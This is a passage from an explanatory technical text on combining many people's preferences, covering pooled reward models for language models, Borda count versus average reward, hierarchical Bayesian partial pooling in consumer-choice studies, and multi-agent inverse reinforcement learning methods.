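Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models, fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note that the site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, and warn that its ranking can be highly sensitive to which pairs of models users see. They prove that such sensitivity is possible, but don't measure how much the choice of pairs has changed the actual leaderboard.

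Shirali and colleagues looked for the effect in surveys by the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They divided respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned to neither party or refused to say (7%). They then used the logistic model to turn each group's answers into rewards, where the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the share of the group who chose it, plus a constant.

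When all answers were sampled equally often, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, though every group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely", which Republicans ranked first and the unaffiliated group ranked second, had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability to different answers changed the Borda winner.

The researchers chose this question because it showed the problem, and they report that Borda count and average reward agreed on most questions. They also tested 1,519 questions from 19 surveys and found that changing how the alternatives were sampled could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases (20%) and the top answer in 136 (9%). In half of the affected questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough.

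These figures are only a rough guide to how pooled reward models behave. Each respondent picked one answer from a list, so the pairwise contests are reconstructions. The answers also describe the respondents themselves, and someone who is unlikely to buy an electric car may not want everyone else to give the same answer. The analysis also treats each political group as a single agent, which hides any disagreement within it.

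### What should a single reward represent?

An analyst who wants to know what one commuter prefers does not need a collective ranking, but a developer who releases the same language model to everyone must choose how to combine their preferences. Gölz and colleagues describe the usual pooled reward as the utility of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooled comparisons do not yield a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on how the analyst sampled the pairs and fitted the model.

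Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising average reward, which accounts for the strength of preferences. In one example, 90% of people slightly prefer answer 2, giving it a reward of 1 and answer 1 a reward of 0.5. The other 10% find answer 2 offensive and give it −10, while also giving answer 1 a reward of 0.5. Answer 1 has the higher average reward, 0.5 against −0.1, but people pick answer 2 in 56% of comparisons, so the pooled reward favours answer 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more realistic example, a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

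The Borda winner can be much worse than the best option. Gölz and colleagues consider rewards between 0 and 1 and people who choose a reward of 1 over a reward of 0 about 99.3% of the time. In the worst case their bound allows, the Borda winner's average reward is about 16% of the best available. When there are many options, no method can guarantee more than about 39% from one comparison per person, and more anonymous data of this kind would not help. These are worst cases, and results should be much better for most real populations.

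Averaging rewards requires a common scale across people, but we can't tell from choices alone whether someone has a strong preference or just chooses consistently. A minority can also influence the average without limit. In the last row of the commuter table, 30% of the population outweighs everyone else many times over. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that under-weighting extreme preferences can be good or bad, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

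Borda count is a long-established voting rule that limits each person's influence. Suppose three voters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but B has the higher Borda count, 70% to A's 60%, because every voter ranks B first or second, while two rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability, and many people would consider B the fairer winner.

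Critics reply that Borda count favors bland options over distinctive ones. It can also pass over an option, such as A, that beats every other option head to head. And it can encourage people to misreport their preferences. If A's three supporters all pretended to rank B last, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win.

An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers often end up with Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. But they can choose other rules. If they replace the individual votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, as many do, the pooled reward ranks options by how many majority contests they win. This is the Copeland rule, and it would elect A. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows more generally that changing the loss function, the formula that training minimises,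 changes which voting rule the reward follows.

A third possible target is the welfare of the worst-off. In the summary-length example, a long summary gives type A a reward of 4 and the other two types nothing, while a medium summary gives everyone 1. Maximizing average reward therefore selects the long summary, which is worthless to two-thirds of the readers, while maximizing the lowest reward selects the medium one, as Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues discuss a milder rule that multiplies everyone's rewards together. It ranks an option worth 2 to everyone above one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, although both average 2.

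Shirali and colleagues object that who is worst off cannot be inferred from choices. Subtracting 10 from all of type B's rewards would not change any of B's choices, but it would make B the worst-off reader at every summary length, and the rule would pick B's favourite, the short summary. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards give a ranking that stays the same under such shifts. A developer can still protect the worst-off if they can defend a common zero point, such as the value of getting no answer, but that information has to come from outside the comparisons.

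Shirali and colleagues consider the choice among such targets a social and policy question, and the mathematics doesn't seem to settle it. But under any of these targets, it is hard to defend the way the usual pooled reward's ranking can change with the mix of alternatives, which developers often choose for reasons unrelated to fairness. A developer who wants Borda count should at least choose deliberately which alternatives each answer is compared with.

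### When complete pooling is right

Complete pooling is the best choice when agents are alike, because every observation then helps estimate the same weights. Agents don't have to be identical for it to work reasonably well. Shirali and colleagues suggest that Borda count and average reward agreed on most Pew questions because the political groups often gave similar answers.

The pooled ranking can also match the ranking by average reward when people differ a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does, except for some unusual distributions, if people's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each option. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because opinions about Pell Grant information vary far more than opinions about most other advice.

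Complete pooling is also suitable when the analyst only needs to predict aggregate behaviour under conditions like those in the data. The pooled weight of 0.45 correctly predicts that 61% of the commuters will take the train tomorrow, which is all a transport operator needs to know to decide how many carriages to run. But if the operator is considering a 4-dollar surcharge, the same weight would predict fewer than half the passengers who would actually turn up.

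## How does partial pooling combine an agent's own data with everyone else's?

For commuters split evenly between w = 3 and w = −1, the single pooled weight gave a predicted train share of 18% after a 4-dollar surcharge, but the true share was 39%. The forecast was poor because one weight cannot represent how much the commuters differ. A normal distribution of weights with the same mean (1) and variance (4) gives a forecast of about 35%. Partial pooling starts from a distribution like this one and uses it to improve the estimate for each commuter.

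### A model with two levels

The upper level of the model is the population distribution of weights, usually a normal one with mean m and variance τ²:

w ~ Normal(m, τ²)

The lower level is the logistic choice model, which turns a commuter's weight into her probability p of taking the train. Simulating a commuter means drawing her weight once, then tossing a coin every morning that has probability p of landing on "train".

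Inference runs the other way, from the mornings back to the weight. If a commuter took the train on k of n mornings, Bayes' rule scores each candidate weight by multiplying two things:

score of w = (how common w is in the population) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The first factor lowers the score of weights that few agents have. The second is the likelihood, which is the only factor that separate estimation uses. Rescaling the scores to sum to one gives the posterior distribution, and its peak or average can serve as the estimate.

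In the examples that follow, the population has m = 1 and τ² = 0.25. About 95% of commuters then have weights between 0 and 2, which means that they take the train on 50% to 88% of mornings in the long run. If Ada, Bea and Carl belong to this population, their ten mornings each give these results:

| Train mornings out of 10 | Estimated w, separate estimation | Most probable w, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
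| 10 | infinite | 1.47 |
| 9 (Ada) | 2.20 | 1.29 |
| 7 (Bea) | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 2 (Carl) | −1.39 | 0.15 |

Bea's estimate hardly changes because it was already close to the population mean. Carl took the bus on eight mornings and still gets a weight slightly above zero, which is a mistake if he really is an unusual commuter.

The commuter with ten train mornings now has a finite estimate, but most of it comes from the population. In their 2003 review, *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, Rossi and Allenby make this point about shoppers who never buy some of the available products. These shoppers' records set no limit on some of the weights, so the assumed population distribution largely determines what the analyst concludes about them.

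### How far the estimate moves

A simple formula shows how much the agent's own data count. The analyst has two guesses at a commuter's weight. Her own estimate, ŵ, misses by an amount with variance v, because ten mornings are a small sample. The population mean m misses by an amount with variance τ², because that is how far commuters typically lie from it. Suppose the analyst mixes the two guesses, giving a share b to her own estimate:

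estimate = b ŵ + (1 − b) m

The two errors are unrelated, since one comes from the luck of the recorded mornings and the other from who the commuter is. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the true weight, is therefore b²v + (1 − b)²τ². It is smallest where its slope is zero, which requires bv = (1 − b)τ². Solving for b gives:

b = τ² / (τ² + v)

With this b, the mean squared error is τ²v / (τ² + v). If both errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives the same estimate, and the posterior variance equals this mean squared error.

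For ten mornings, v is 0.51, so b = 0.25 / 0.76, or about a third. A commuter whose own estimate is 2.0 gets a partially pooled estimate of 0.33 × 2.0 + 0.67 × 1 = 1.33. The 95% range for her true weight is still roughly 0.5 to 2.1, compared with 0.6 to 3.4 under separate estimation.

The share b grows with the number of mornings:

| Mornings recorded | Share given to own data | Error, separate estimation | Error, population mean alone | Error, partial pooling |
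|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.051 | 0.25 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.0051 | 0.25 | 0.0050 |

With fewer than about 20 mornings of data, the population mean is, on average, a better estimate of a commuter's preferences than one based on her choices alone. Partial pooling is better than both at every length of record, though by 1,000 mornings its gain over using her choices alone is only 2%.

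The formula can also be written as 1/error = 1/v + 1/τ². Since 1/v grows in proportion to the number of mornings, the term 1/τ² is equivalent to a fixed number of them, about 20 here. Knowing the population therefore improves a commuter's estimate as much as 20 extra mornings would, whether she has 10 on record or 100. In a less varied population it would be equivalent to more mornings, about 100 if τ² were 0.05.

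### How good is the approximation?

The formula uses one value of v for everybody, but the sampling variance depends on the commuter's weight, and very short records do not give normally distributed estimates. Ada took the train on nine mornings out of ten, which gives less information about her weight than v = 0.51 implies. The formula puts her at 1.39, while the exact calculation gives 1.29. Rossi and Allenby warn that choice models may need as many as 1,000 observations per parameter before large-sample approximations become accurate. Analysts therefore usually compute the posterior distribution directly and use the formula as a guide.

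It is a good guide in at least one simulation. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, created 50 data sets of 300 artificial customers who chose repeatedly among three options. Two of the customers' weights varied across the population, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The researchers gave their method the true population distribution and measured how far its estimates lay from each customer's true weights. For one customer, they report a remaining variance of 0.33 after ten choices, which corresponds to v = 0.5 in the formula. The errors at other record lengths then follow without any further fitting:

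| Choices per customer | Average absolute error in the simulation | Average absolute error from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The first ten choices remove almost half of the error, and the next forty remove only another quarter of it.

### Learning the mean and the spread

All of these figures are for an analyst who already knows m and τ². In practice, the analyst has to estimate both from the same records used to estimate the individual weights.

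The mean is easier to estimate than τ², because errors in individual estimates largely cancel when there are many agents. Separate estimates are more spread out than the true weights, with a variance of about τ² + v, so the analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting v from that variance. For a thousand commuters with ten mornings each, the estimates would have a variance of about 0.76, and subtracting 0.51 would leave 0.25, with a standard error of 0.03. With only 20 commuters, the standard error would be 0.25, as large as τ² itself, and the subtraction would have a 15% chance of giving zero or a negative number.

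This subtraction fails when any estimate is infinite, as it is for a customer who takes the train every morning. Even at w = 1, about 4% of ten-morning records consist entirely of train trips. Revelt and Train avoid the problem by not estimating each customer's weight separately. For a candidate m and τ², their program draws many weights from the population distribution. For each customer, it calculates the probability of the whole record under each draw and averages the results. It then multiplies the averages together and searches for the m and τ² that maximize the product. A record of ten train mornings causes no difficulty, because its average probability is a number between 0 and 1.

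The simplest approach, called empirical Bayes, is to use the best-fitting m and τ² as if they were known. Under full Bayes, also called hierarchical Bayes, the analyst gives m and τ² a prior distribution and averages over all the values that remain plausible after seeing the data. Suppose that m = 1, and that τ² = 0 and τ² = 0.5 remain equally plausible. A commuter whose own estimate is 2.0 would get 1.0 under the first value of τ² and 1.5 under the second, so her full Bayes estimate would be 1.25. An analyst using empirical Bayes would pick one value of τ² and report more confidence than the data justify.

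The difference between empirical Bayes and full Bayes matters most when there are few agents. If the estimate of τ² from the 20 commuters were 0, empirical Bayes would treat them all as identical, while full Bayes would allow that they might differ. With hundreds of agents, the estimates of m and τ² are usually precise enough that the two methods nearly agree, which is why Rossi and Allenby call empirical Bayes an approximation to full Bayes.

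Full Bayes requires averages over thousands of unknown weights at once, which was impractical until simulation methods spread in the 1990s. Allenby and Rossi's chapter on hierarchical Bayes sets out the usual loop:

1. Draw a plausible set of weights for each respondent, given that respondent's choices and the current guess at the population distribution.
2. Draw a plausible population mean, given everyone's current weights.
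3. Draw a plausible population variance, given the same weights and the new mean.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the draws.

The second and third steps don't use the choices directly, because the choices affect the population estimates only through the individual weights. In the chapter's main example, the program ran the loop 20,000 times, and the draws stabilized after about 6,000 iterations.

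In both methods, the strength of the pull towards the mean therefore comes from the data and not from the analyst.

### Shrinkage without a real population

A theorem from the 1950s shows that shrinkage can improve estimates overall even when the agents have nothing in common, although describing their weights as draws from a population seems to assume some similarity between them.

Suppose an analyst measures J quantities once each, with independent normal errors that all have the same known variance v. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. In 1956, the statistician Charles Stein proved that when J is three or more, a rule that moves the measurements towards a common point has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. He and Willard James published an explicit formula in 1961. A widely used variant moves each measurement y towards the average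 measurement ȳ, and it needs at least four quantities:

estimate = ȳ + (1 − (J − 3)v / S) × (y − ȳ), where S is the sum of all the squared distances (y − ȳ)²

The rule works because random errors tend to scatter the measurements more widely than the true values, and pulling the measurements in corrects for this. On average, S exceeds the squared spread of the true values by (J − 1)v. S divided by J − 1 estimates τ² + v, so the factor in brackets is approximately τ² / (τ² + v), the same share b as in partial pooling. James and Stein's rule is therefore a form of empirical Bayes, but its proof holds for any fixed set of true values, whether or not they came from a population.

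A standard example combines the speed of light, tea consumption in Taiwan and the weight of hogs in Montana. In units that give the three measurements equal error variances, shrinking them together lowers their expected total error, but the gain is tiny unless the true values happen to lie close to the point of shrinkage. For four quantities spaced ten standard errors apart, the formula reduces the expected total error by about 0.05%. Large gains still require agents who resemble each other. Under the theorem's conditions, an analyst who wrongly expects a resemblance does not increase the expected total error, because the formula barely moves estimates that are widely spread.

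The same formula shows how much having to estimate m and τ² adds to the error. If commuters come from the population in the earlier examples, with v = 0.51, the expected squared error per commuter is 0.42 with 4 commuters, 0.22 with 20, 0.18 with 100 and 0.17 with 1,000. Partial pooling therefore improves little on separate estimation when there are only 4 commuters, but with 100 it does almost as well as if the analyst had known m and τ² from the start.

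The guarantee covers only the total error, so the error for an individual agent can rise, and it tends to rise for those furthest from the average. Choice data also don't meet the theorem's conditions, because v differs between agents, the analyst has to estimate it, and the estimates are sometimes infinite. For commuters, the theorem therefore explains why shrinkage tends to help but does not prove that it will.

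### Hierarchical Bayes in consumer choice

Marketing researchers adopted these models early because they had many respondents but little data on each. One of the first papers, *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* (1996), proposed using shortened questionnaires to recover the differences between respondents, even though each person rates too few products for a separate estimate of their preferences.

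Allenby and Rossi's main example is a survey for a regional bank that wanted to sell credit cards outside its home area. Each of the 946 customers surveyed made 13 to 17 choices between two cards. The model had 14 weights for features such as the interest rate, the annual fee and whether the bank was out of state. Each customer compared only some of the features, so no customer's choices were enough on their own to estimate all 14 weights.

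When the model has several weights per person, the population distribution also includes the correlations between them. Customers who cared more about a low annual fee tended to mind an out-of-state bank less, with a correlation of 0.55. The published variances imply that each extra point on a customer's fee weight raises the expected out-of-state weight by 0.6. Someone's answers about fees therefore change the model's estimate of how they feel about out-of-state banks, even if they never answered a question about them.

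The spread of preferences also mattered to the bank. On average, customers penalised an out-of-state card by about 3.8 points, which either a low fixed interest rate (4.9 points) or a low annual fee (4.2) would offset. The low interest rate was the better offer on average, but preferences about the low-fee card varied more, and 7.5% of its estimated distribution lay above a net value of 10, compared with 4.5% for the low-interest card. If the bank needed customers with such strong preferences, the low fee would attract more of them. Complete pooling could not have shown this, because it doesn't estimate the spread.

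Individual estimates remained imprecise. For one randomly selected respondent, the posterior distributions of all six weights plotted in the chapter are wide, and two are centred near zero. Allenby and Rossi warn that treating such estimates as exact leads to overconfident predictions.

Testing the estimates requires choices that were not used to produce them. Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, used a survey of 361 residential electricity customers. Each customer chose 12 times among four hypothetical suppliers that differed in price, contract length, type of company, and whether rates varied by time of day or season. Huber and Train estimated six weights per customer from the first 11 choices and predicted the twelfth, once with full Bayes and once with a maximum-likelihood method close to empirical Bayes.

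Full Bayes picked the right supplier for 71% of customers and maximum likelihood for 72%, where random guessing would get 25%. Both assigned an average probability of 0.63 to the supplier the customer chose, and they made the same prediction for more than 96% of customers. For 361 people with 11 choices each, the extra work of averaging over m and τ² made almost no difference to the predictions. It is less clear how far this generalises. *Differences Between Classical and Bayesian Estimates for Mixed Logit Models* (2017), a replication study, notes that the belief that the two methods give similar results rested mainly on this one data set.

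Both of Huber and Train's methods use partial pooling, so their comparison cannot show how much the pooling contributed. Revelt and Train come closer to measuring this, using electricity surveys from the same research institute. They also held out each customer's last choice, and they report that predictions using the customer's own earlier choices were far more accurate than predictions from the population distribution alone. Customers therefore differed enough for individual estimates to be useful, and 7 to 11 choices provided enough information to make them. A comparison with separate estimation would be a better test of the value of other people's data, but with six weights and so few choices per person, many customers would probably have had no finite separate estimate.

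### Hierarchical models of demonstrations

The same two levels work for inverse reinforcement learning. The population distribution is then over reward functions, and the lower level gives the probability of a demonstration instead of a single choice. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf built two such models, both fully Bayesian.

Their first model draws each agent's reward function from the population distribution and separately draws the agent's consistency c. The logistic formula for long-run values turns these two draws into a probability for each action. The model requires rewards to be nonnegative and to add up to one across all states. This fixes their overall scale, so the analyst no longer confuses a strong preference with a consistent agent, as happened with μ and w in the commuter example.

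The other model doesn't use the logistic formula. It starts from the demonstration and infers which policies the agent might have been following. For each of these policies and each candidate reward function, it calculates how much reward the agent would lose by following that policy instead of an optimal one. The analyst supplies a prior distribution for that loss, such as one that makes large losses exponentially less likely than small ones. The model then assigns most of the probability to reward functions under which the agent looks reasonably competent.

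Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the models on simulated agents. In a small environment where states form a chain, they divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten reward functions. The first model's advantage over simply imitating the demonstrated behaviour grew with the number of reward functions. In another experiment, with randomly generated environments, each agent had its own reward function and supplied a single 50-step demonstration. The hierarchical model found better policies than an otherwise similar model that assumed one reward function for all agents, which amounts to complete pooling. As agents were added, the hierarchical model's results improved and the pooled model's slowly got worse.

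Theory predicts this result, since extra agents help to estimate a population distribution but only add conflicting evidence about a single shared reward. The test was also favourable, because the simulated rewards came from the same type of two-level distribution that the model assumed. The rewards of real people or animals might not follow such a distribution.

Computation was also an obstacle. The simplest version of the first model samples reward functions at random from the population distribution and gives more weight to those that fit the demonstrations. Fewer samples fit longer demonstrations, so this method became very inefficient when the data were most informative.

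### A penalty on distance from the average

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sought a cheaper method, because they considered the hierarchical calculation intractable even for environments of moderate size. They kept an existing method for single agents, which uses the logistic formula with long-run values that allow for the agent's future choices also being noisy. To this they added a penalty for reward weights that lie far from the average. For each agent, the method looks for the weights w that maximise

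(log-likelihood of the agent's demonstrations) − (λ/2) × ‖w − w̄‖²

Here w̄ is the average of all the agents' current weights, ‖w − w̄‖² is the sum of the squared differences between w and w̄, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper prints the loss with a plus sign before the penalty, but maximising that would favour weights far from the average. The printed gradient, which is used to adjust the weights, subtracts λ(w − w̄), consistent with the minus sign given here.

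The penalty has the same effect as a normal population distribution with variance τ² = 1/λ, because the logarithm of that distribution contains the term −(w − m)²/(2τ²). For the commuters, λ = 4 corresponds to τ² = 0.25. Gleave and Habryka's method estimates the population mean from the data, but the analyst has to choose the variance. The method returns a single best set of weights, with no measure of uncertainty.

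The printed formulas also disagree because the loss sums the log-likelihoods of an agent's demonstrations, while the gradient averages over them. If the program used the average, a fixed λ would pull just as hard after 100 demonstrations as after one, whereas in the two-level model the pull should weaken as an agent's own data accumulate.

The researchers tested the method in a 9 × 9 grid whose open cells contained dirt, grass, lava, gold or silver. A move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Three simulated agents agreed about dirt, grass and lava. Agent A liked silver and was neutral about gold, agent B liked gold and was neutral about silver, and agent A+B liked both. The program had no information about which cells held the same material, so it had to learn a separate reward for every cell. It received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two agents and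 between 1 and 100 from the third, whose reward it had to infer. The researchers ran each version five times.

With partial pooling, two demonstrations from the third agent were enough for near-optimal behaviour in all five runs, and one was enough in the best run. Separate estimation needed at least 50 demonstrations in its best run, and several runs still had a negative total reward after 100. Complete pooling did well for agent A+B, because a route that suits either A or B also suits an agent who likes both metals, but it never reached a positive total reward for A or B.

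With 2,000 demonstrations from the other two agents but none from the third, every method failed on both A and B. The program could learn from the others' data what all three agents agreed on, such as avoiding lava, and then needed the third agent's one or two demonstrations only to learn which metal that agent wanted.

The strength of the penalty, λ, mattered when demonstrations were scarce. Gleave and Habryka tried values from 0.01 to 1, and 0.1 gave the best average result and the least variation between runs. Results varied widely with λ = 0.01 because the penalty did little to steady the estimates. They also varied widely with λ = 1, and the researchers suspect that such a strong penalty made the third agent's estimate too sensitive to the particular demonstrations from the other two. After 20 demonstrations, every value gave near-optimal behaviour, so even a poorly chosen penalty beat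 separate estimation in this grid.

The experiment is a convincing early demonstration of partial pooling in IRL, but the contrast between 2 and 50 demonstrations overstates what one could expect elsewhere. It leaves out the 2,000 demonstrations from the other agents, and pooling saves effort only if someone has already collected those. The agents differed over only two of five materials and shared one environment with known rules. The researchers also used the best-performing λ for the main comparison, but someone with only two demonstrations from a new agent would not have the results needed to choose it.

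Gleave and Habryka also tried to extend the idea to rewards computed by neural networks. Penalising the distance between two networks' parameters makes little sense there, because a small change in some parameters can alter the reward greatly, while a large change in others has no effect. Instead, they had the program learn a shared starting point from which a little more training should produce each agent's reward. They tested this on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each side, one worth 100 points and the other worth −100.

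When the rewarding flag was always on the same side, separate estimation did nearly as well as possible with a handful of demonstrations, so there was little for pooling to improve. When the side changed at random between runs, separate estimation could not reliably find a good solution even with 100 demonstrations, and pooling failed too. The underlying IRL method apparently could not learn from an agent whose best route was sometimes left and sometimes right, and a better starting point did not fix this.

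## What can agents share besides an average?

In Gleave and Habryka's grid world, the agents agreed about most materials, so the average of the other agents' rewards was a good first guess at a new agent's rewards. But an average is often a poor guess. If half of all commuters have w = 3 and the other half have w = −1, nobody is near the mean of 1. And if a commuter has never travelled in snow, pulling her estimates towards the mean makes her estimated preference in snow the same as the average commuter's, whatever she does in other weather.

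The model in the credit-card survey used correlations between weights as well as an average. IRL researchers have taken this idea further. Some assume that agents fall into a few groups and that all agents in a group have the same reward. Others look for a starting point from which they can quickly learn any agent's reward, or assume that all agents' rewards combine the same few components in different proportions.

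### Groups with the same reward

An analyst who believes in groups has to work out both who belongs to which group and what each group wants. Either would be easy if the other were known. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, solve the two problems in turn with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard clustering algorithm. The analyst fixes the number of groups, guesses a reward for each, and repeats two steps:

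1. Calculate how probable each demonstration is under each group's reward, and from that the probability that it belongs to each group.
2. Fit each group's reward to all the demonstrations, counting each one in proportion to its probability of belonging to the group.

Ada, Bea and Carl took the train on nine, seven and two of their ten mornings. Suppose the analyst starts with two groups of equal size and guesses w = 2 for one and w = −1 for the other. Bea's record is more than 17 times as probable under w = 2 as under w = −1, so there is a 95% probability that she belongs to the first group. Ada almost certainly belongs there too, and Carl almost certainly belongs to the second. Refitting moves the weights to 1.40 and −1.23, and after a few more rounds they settle near 1.4 and −1.4.

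Ada and Bea now have the same weight, as if the analyst had applied complete pooling to them. Carl is alone in his group, so his estimate is practically the −1.39 he would get from separate estimation. The analyst fits each group's reward only to its own members' demonstrations, so data from one group doesn't inform the estimates for another. In the grid world, demonstrations from agents who like silver would not help to estimate how much the agents who like gold dislike lava.

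Groups are still useful, because choosing between a few known rewards takes much less data than estimating a new one. If two equally common groups have weights of 1.39 and −1.39, five mornings of data place a new commuter in the right group 94% of the time. Estimating each commuter's weight separately would give no finite answer for a third of these five-morning records.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues demonstrated their method on the preferences of a human driver in a simple highway simulator. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a later study that used the method to sort students into types by their pedagogical behaviour. That study had to describe each situation with 17 discrete features, and most methods of this kind cannot handle large continuous sets of situations. *An Offline Time-aware Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Evolving Reward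 Functions* (2023) avoids this restriction by fitting a policy, rather than a reward, to each group. It also cuts each record into segments and groups those, so it can account for an agent whose aims change over time.

EM can also get stuck. If the analyst had guessed the same weight for both groups, EM would have assigned every commuter half to each group, both refits would have given the complete-pooling estimate of 0.41, and the algorithm would have stopped there. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) relies less on the analyst's guess by clustering the demonstrations by their features and starting EM from those clusters.

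The number of groups is usually unknown. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) infers it with a Dirichlet process, which is a prior distribution over ways of dividing data into groups. Under this prior, a new demonstration joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a constant α. With α = 1 and three commuters already in groups, a fourth starts a new one with probability 1/4 before the analyst has looked at her record. For the same α, the expected number of groups grows slowly, to about 7.5 for 1,000 commuters. Groupings that explain the commuters' choices well become more probable once the data are included, but the analyst still has to choose α or give it a prior of its own.

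These methods group demonstrations, so one agent can belong to several groups. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, watched workers sort onions at a farm's processing line. The workers switched between picking up onions to inspect them and rolling them, which was faster but less accurate. The researchers had a simulated robot arm imitate both techniques and recovered a reward for each. Their method fits the rewards while keeping the number of groups as small as it can, and they report that it was more accurate than the two earlier methods.

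Groups can also share part of a model. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), all groups share a neural network that turns a description of the situation into reward features, and each group has its own smaller model that weighs those features. Data from every group therefore helps in learning the features, but how much each feature matters to a group is still learned separately.

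Sorting agents into groups works badly when their tastes vary continuously. If commuters' weights are spread evenly between −1 and 3, dividing them into two groups puts very different people together, while dividing them into twenty leaves little data for each group.

### A starting point that adapts quickly

A neural network that computes rewards from images has far too many parameters to estimate from a few demonstrations. Gleave and Habryka tried to learn a shared starting point for such networks, but this brought little benefit in their car-and-flags test. Xu, Ratner and colleagues had more success with the same idea on a larger collection of tasks in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

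Their method needs many training tasks, each with its own demonstrations, which it splits into two sets. It starts from parameters θ and takes a small step that improves the fit to one set, which gives parameters φ for that task:

φ = θ − α × (slope of the loss at θ)

The loss measures how badly the reward explains the demonstrations, and α is the step size. The method then checks how well φ explains the other set, and adjusts θ to improve this fit on average over all tasks. For a new task, the analyst starts at θ and takes a few steps to reduce the loss on the available demonstrations.

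The best parameters to start training from can differ from those that fit all tasks best on average. Suppose the reward has one parameter, θ, whose best value is 1 for task A and 0 for task B, and the demonstrations of task A are nine times as informative, so the loss is 9(θ − 1)² for A and θ² for B. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.9. If one training step on each task closes 90% of the distance to the best value for A but only 10% for B, the average loss after that step is lowest when training starts at θ = 0.1, because the step makes up most of the distance for A and little of it for B. Starting at 0.1 instead of 0.9 cuts the total loss after the step to about an eighth.

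The approach is related to partial pooling. If training stops after a few steps, the estimate stays close to θ, much as a normal population distribution keeps an estimate close to the population mean. Xu and colleagues note that the correspondence is exact only when the log-likelihood is quadratic in the parameters, and is a coarse approximation for a deep neural network.

In one set of tests, an agent had to find a target object in a simulated house, or pick up an object and carry it to another place. The researchers trained on 1,004 tasks and then gave the method five demonstrations of each new task. These were the success rates, averaged over three runs:

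| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Finding, familiar houses | Finding, new houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned starting point | 52.3% | 56.3% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Training from scratch | 42.4% | 48.1% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| Starting from the best average fit | 37.3% | 38.3% | 83.7% | 89.7% |

The learned starting point raised success over training from scratch by 8 to 10 percentage points on the harder carrying tasks, but by only 1 to 3 points on the finding tasks. The method's published overall success rates, 77.3% and 82.6%, overstate the benefit. Weighting its results by the mix of tasks implied by the table's other rows gives about 72% and 80%.

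Starting from the best average fit was worse than starting from random parameters in every column. This is called negative transfer, in which data from other tasks can make the result worse even when the analyst then trains on the right task. In a simpler navigation game, the learned starting point also had a clear advantage with fewer than ten demonstrations, but training from scratch caught up at about 20.

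The method assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. It worked with unfamiliar objects in the navigation game, but those tasks had the same structure as the ones in training. It also requires a model of how the environment works, because each step involves calculating how an agent with the current reward would behave.

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026, preprint) describes two later lines of work, from 2019 and 2023. One infers a short numerical description of each new task from its demonstrations, and the other learns a hierarchy of shared structure. Both need a simulator to try out behaviour, so an analyst who has only past records can't use either.

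### A few components, combined in different proportions

A model with groups gives each agent one of a few rewards. A shared-components model lets every agent have a different reward, but builds all the rewards from the same k components. Each agent has its own k numbers, called loadings, which determine how much of each component goes into its reward. Groups are the special case in which each agent has a loading of 1 on one component and 0 on the rest.

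*Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, 2018) develops such a model for tasks learned one after another, as a household robot might learn chores from its owner. It builds each task's d reward weights from k shared sets of weights, called components. With 50 features and three components, a new task adds three loadings instead of 50 weights. For each task, the method estimates the weights separately, finds a few loadings that approximately reproduce them, and then updates the components. It gives less importance to combinations of weights that the demonstrations reveal little about.

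The separate estimate is a weak point because short records make it unreliable. Later updates to the components can also spoil the rewards for earlier tasks, because those tasks' loadings stay fixed. Mendez and colleagues deal with this by refitting a task's loadings when it comes up again.

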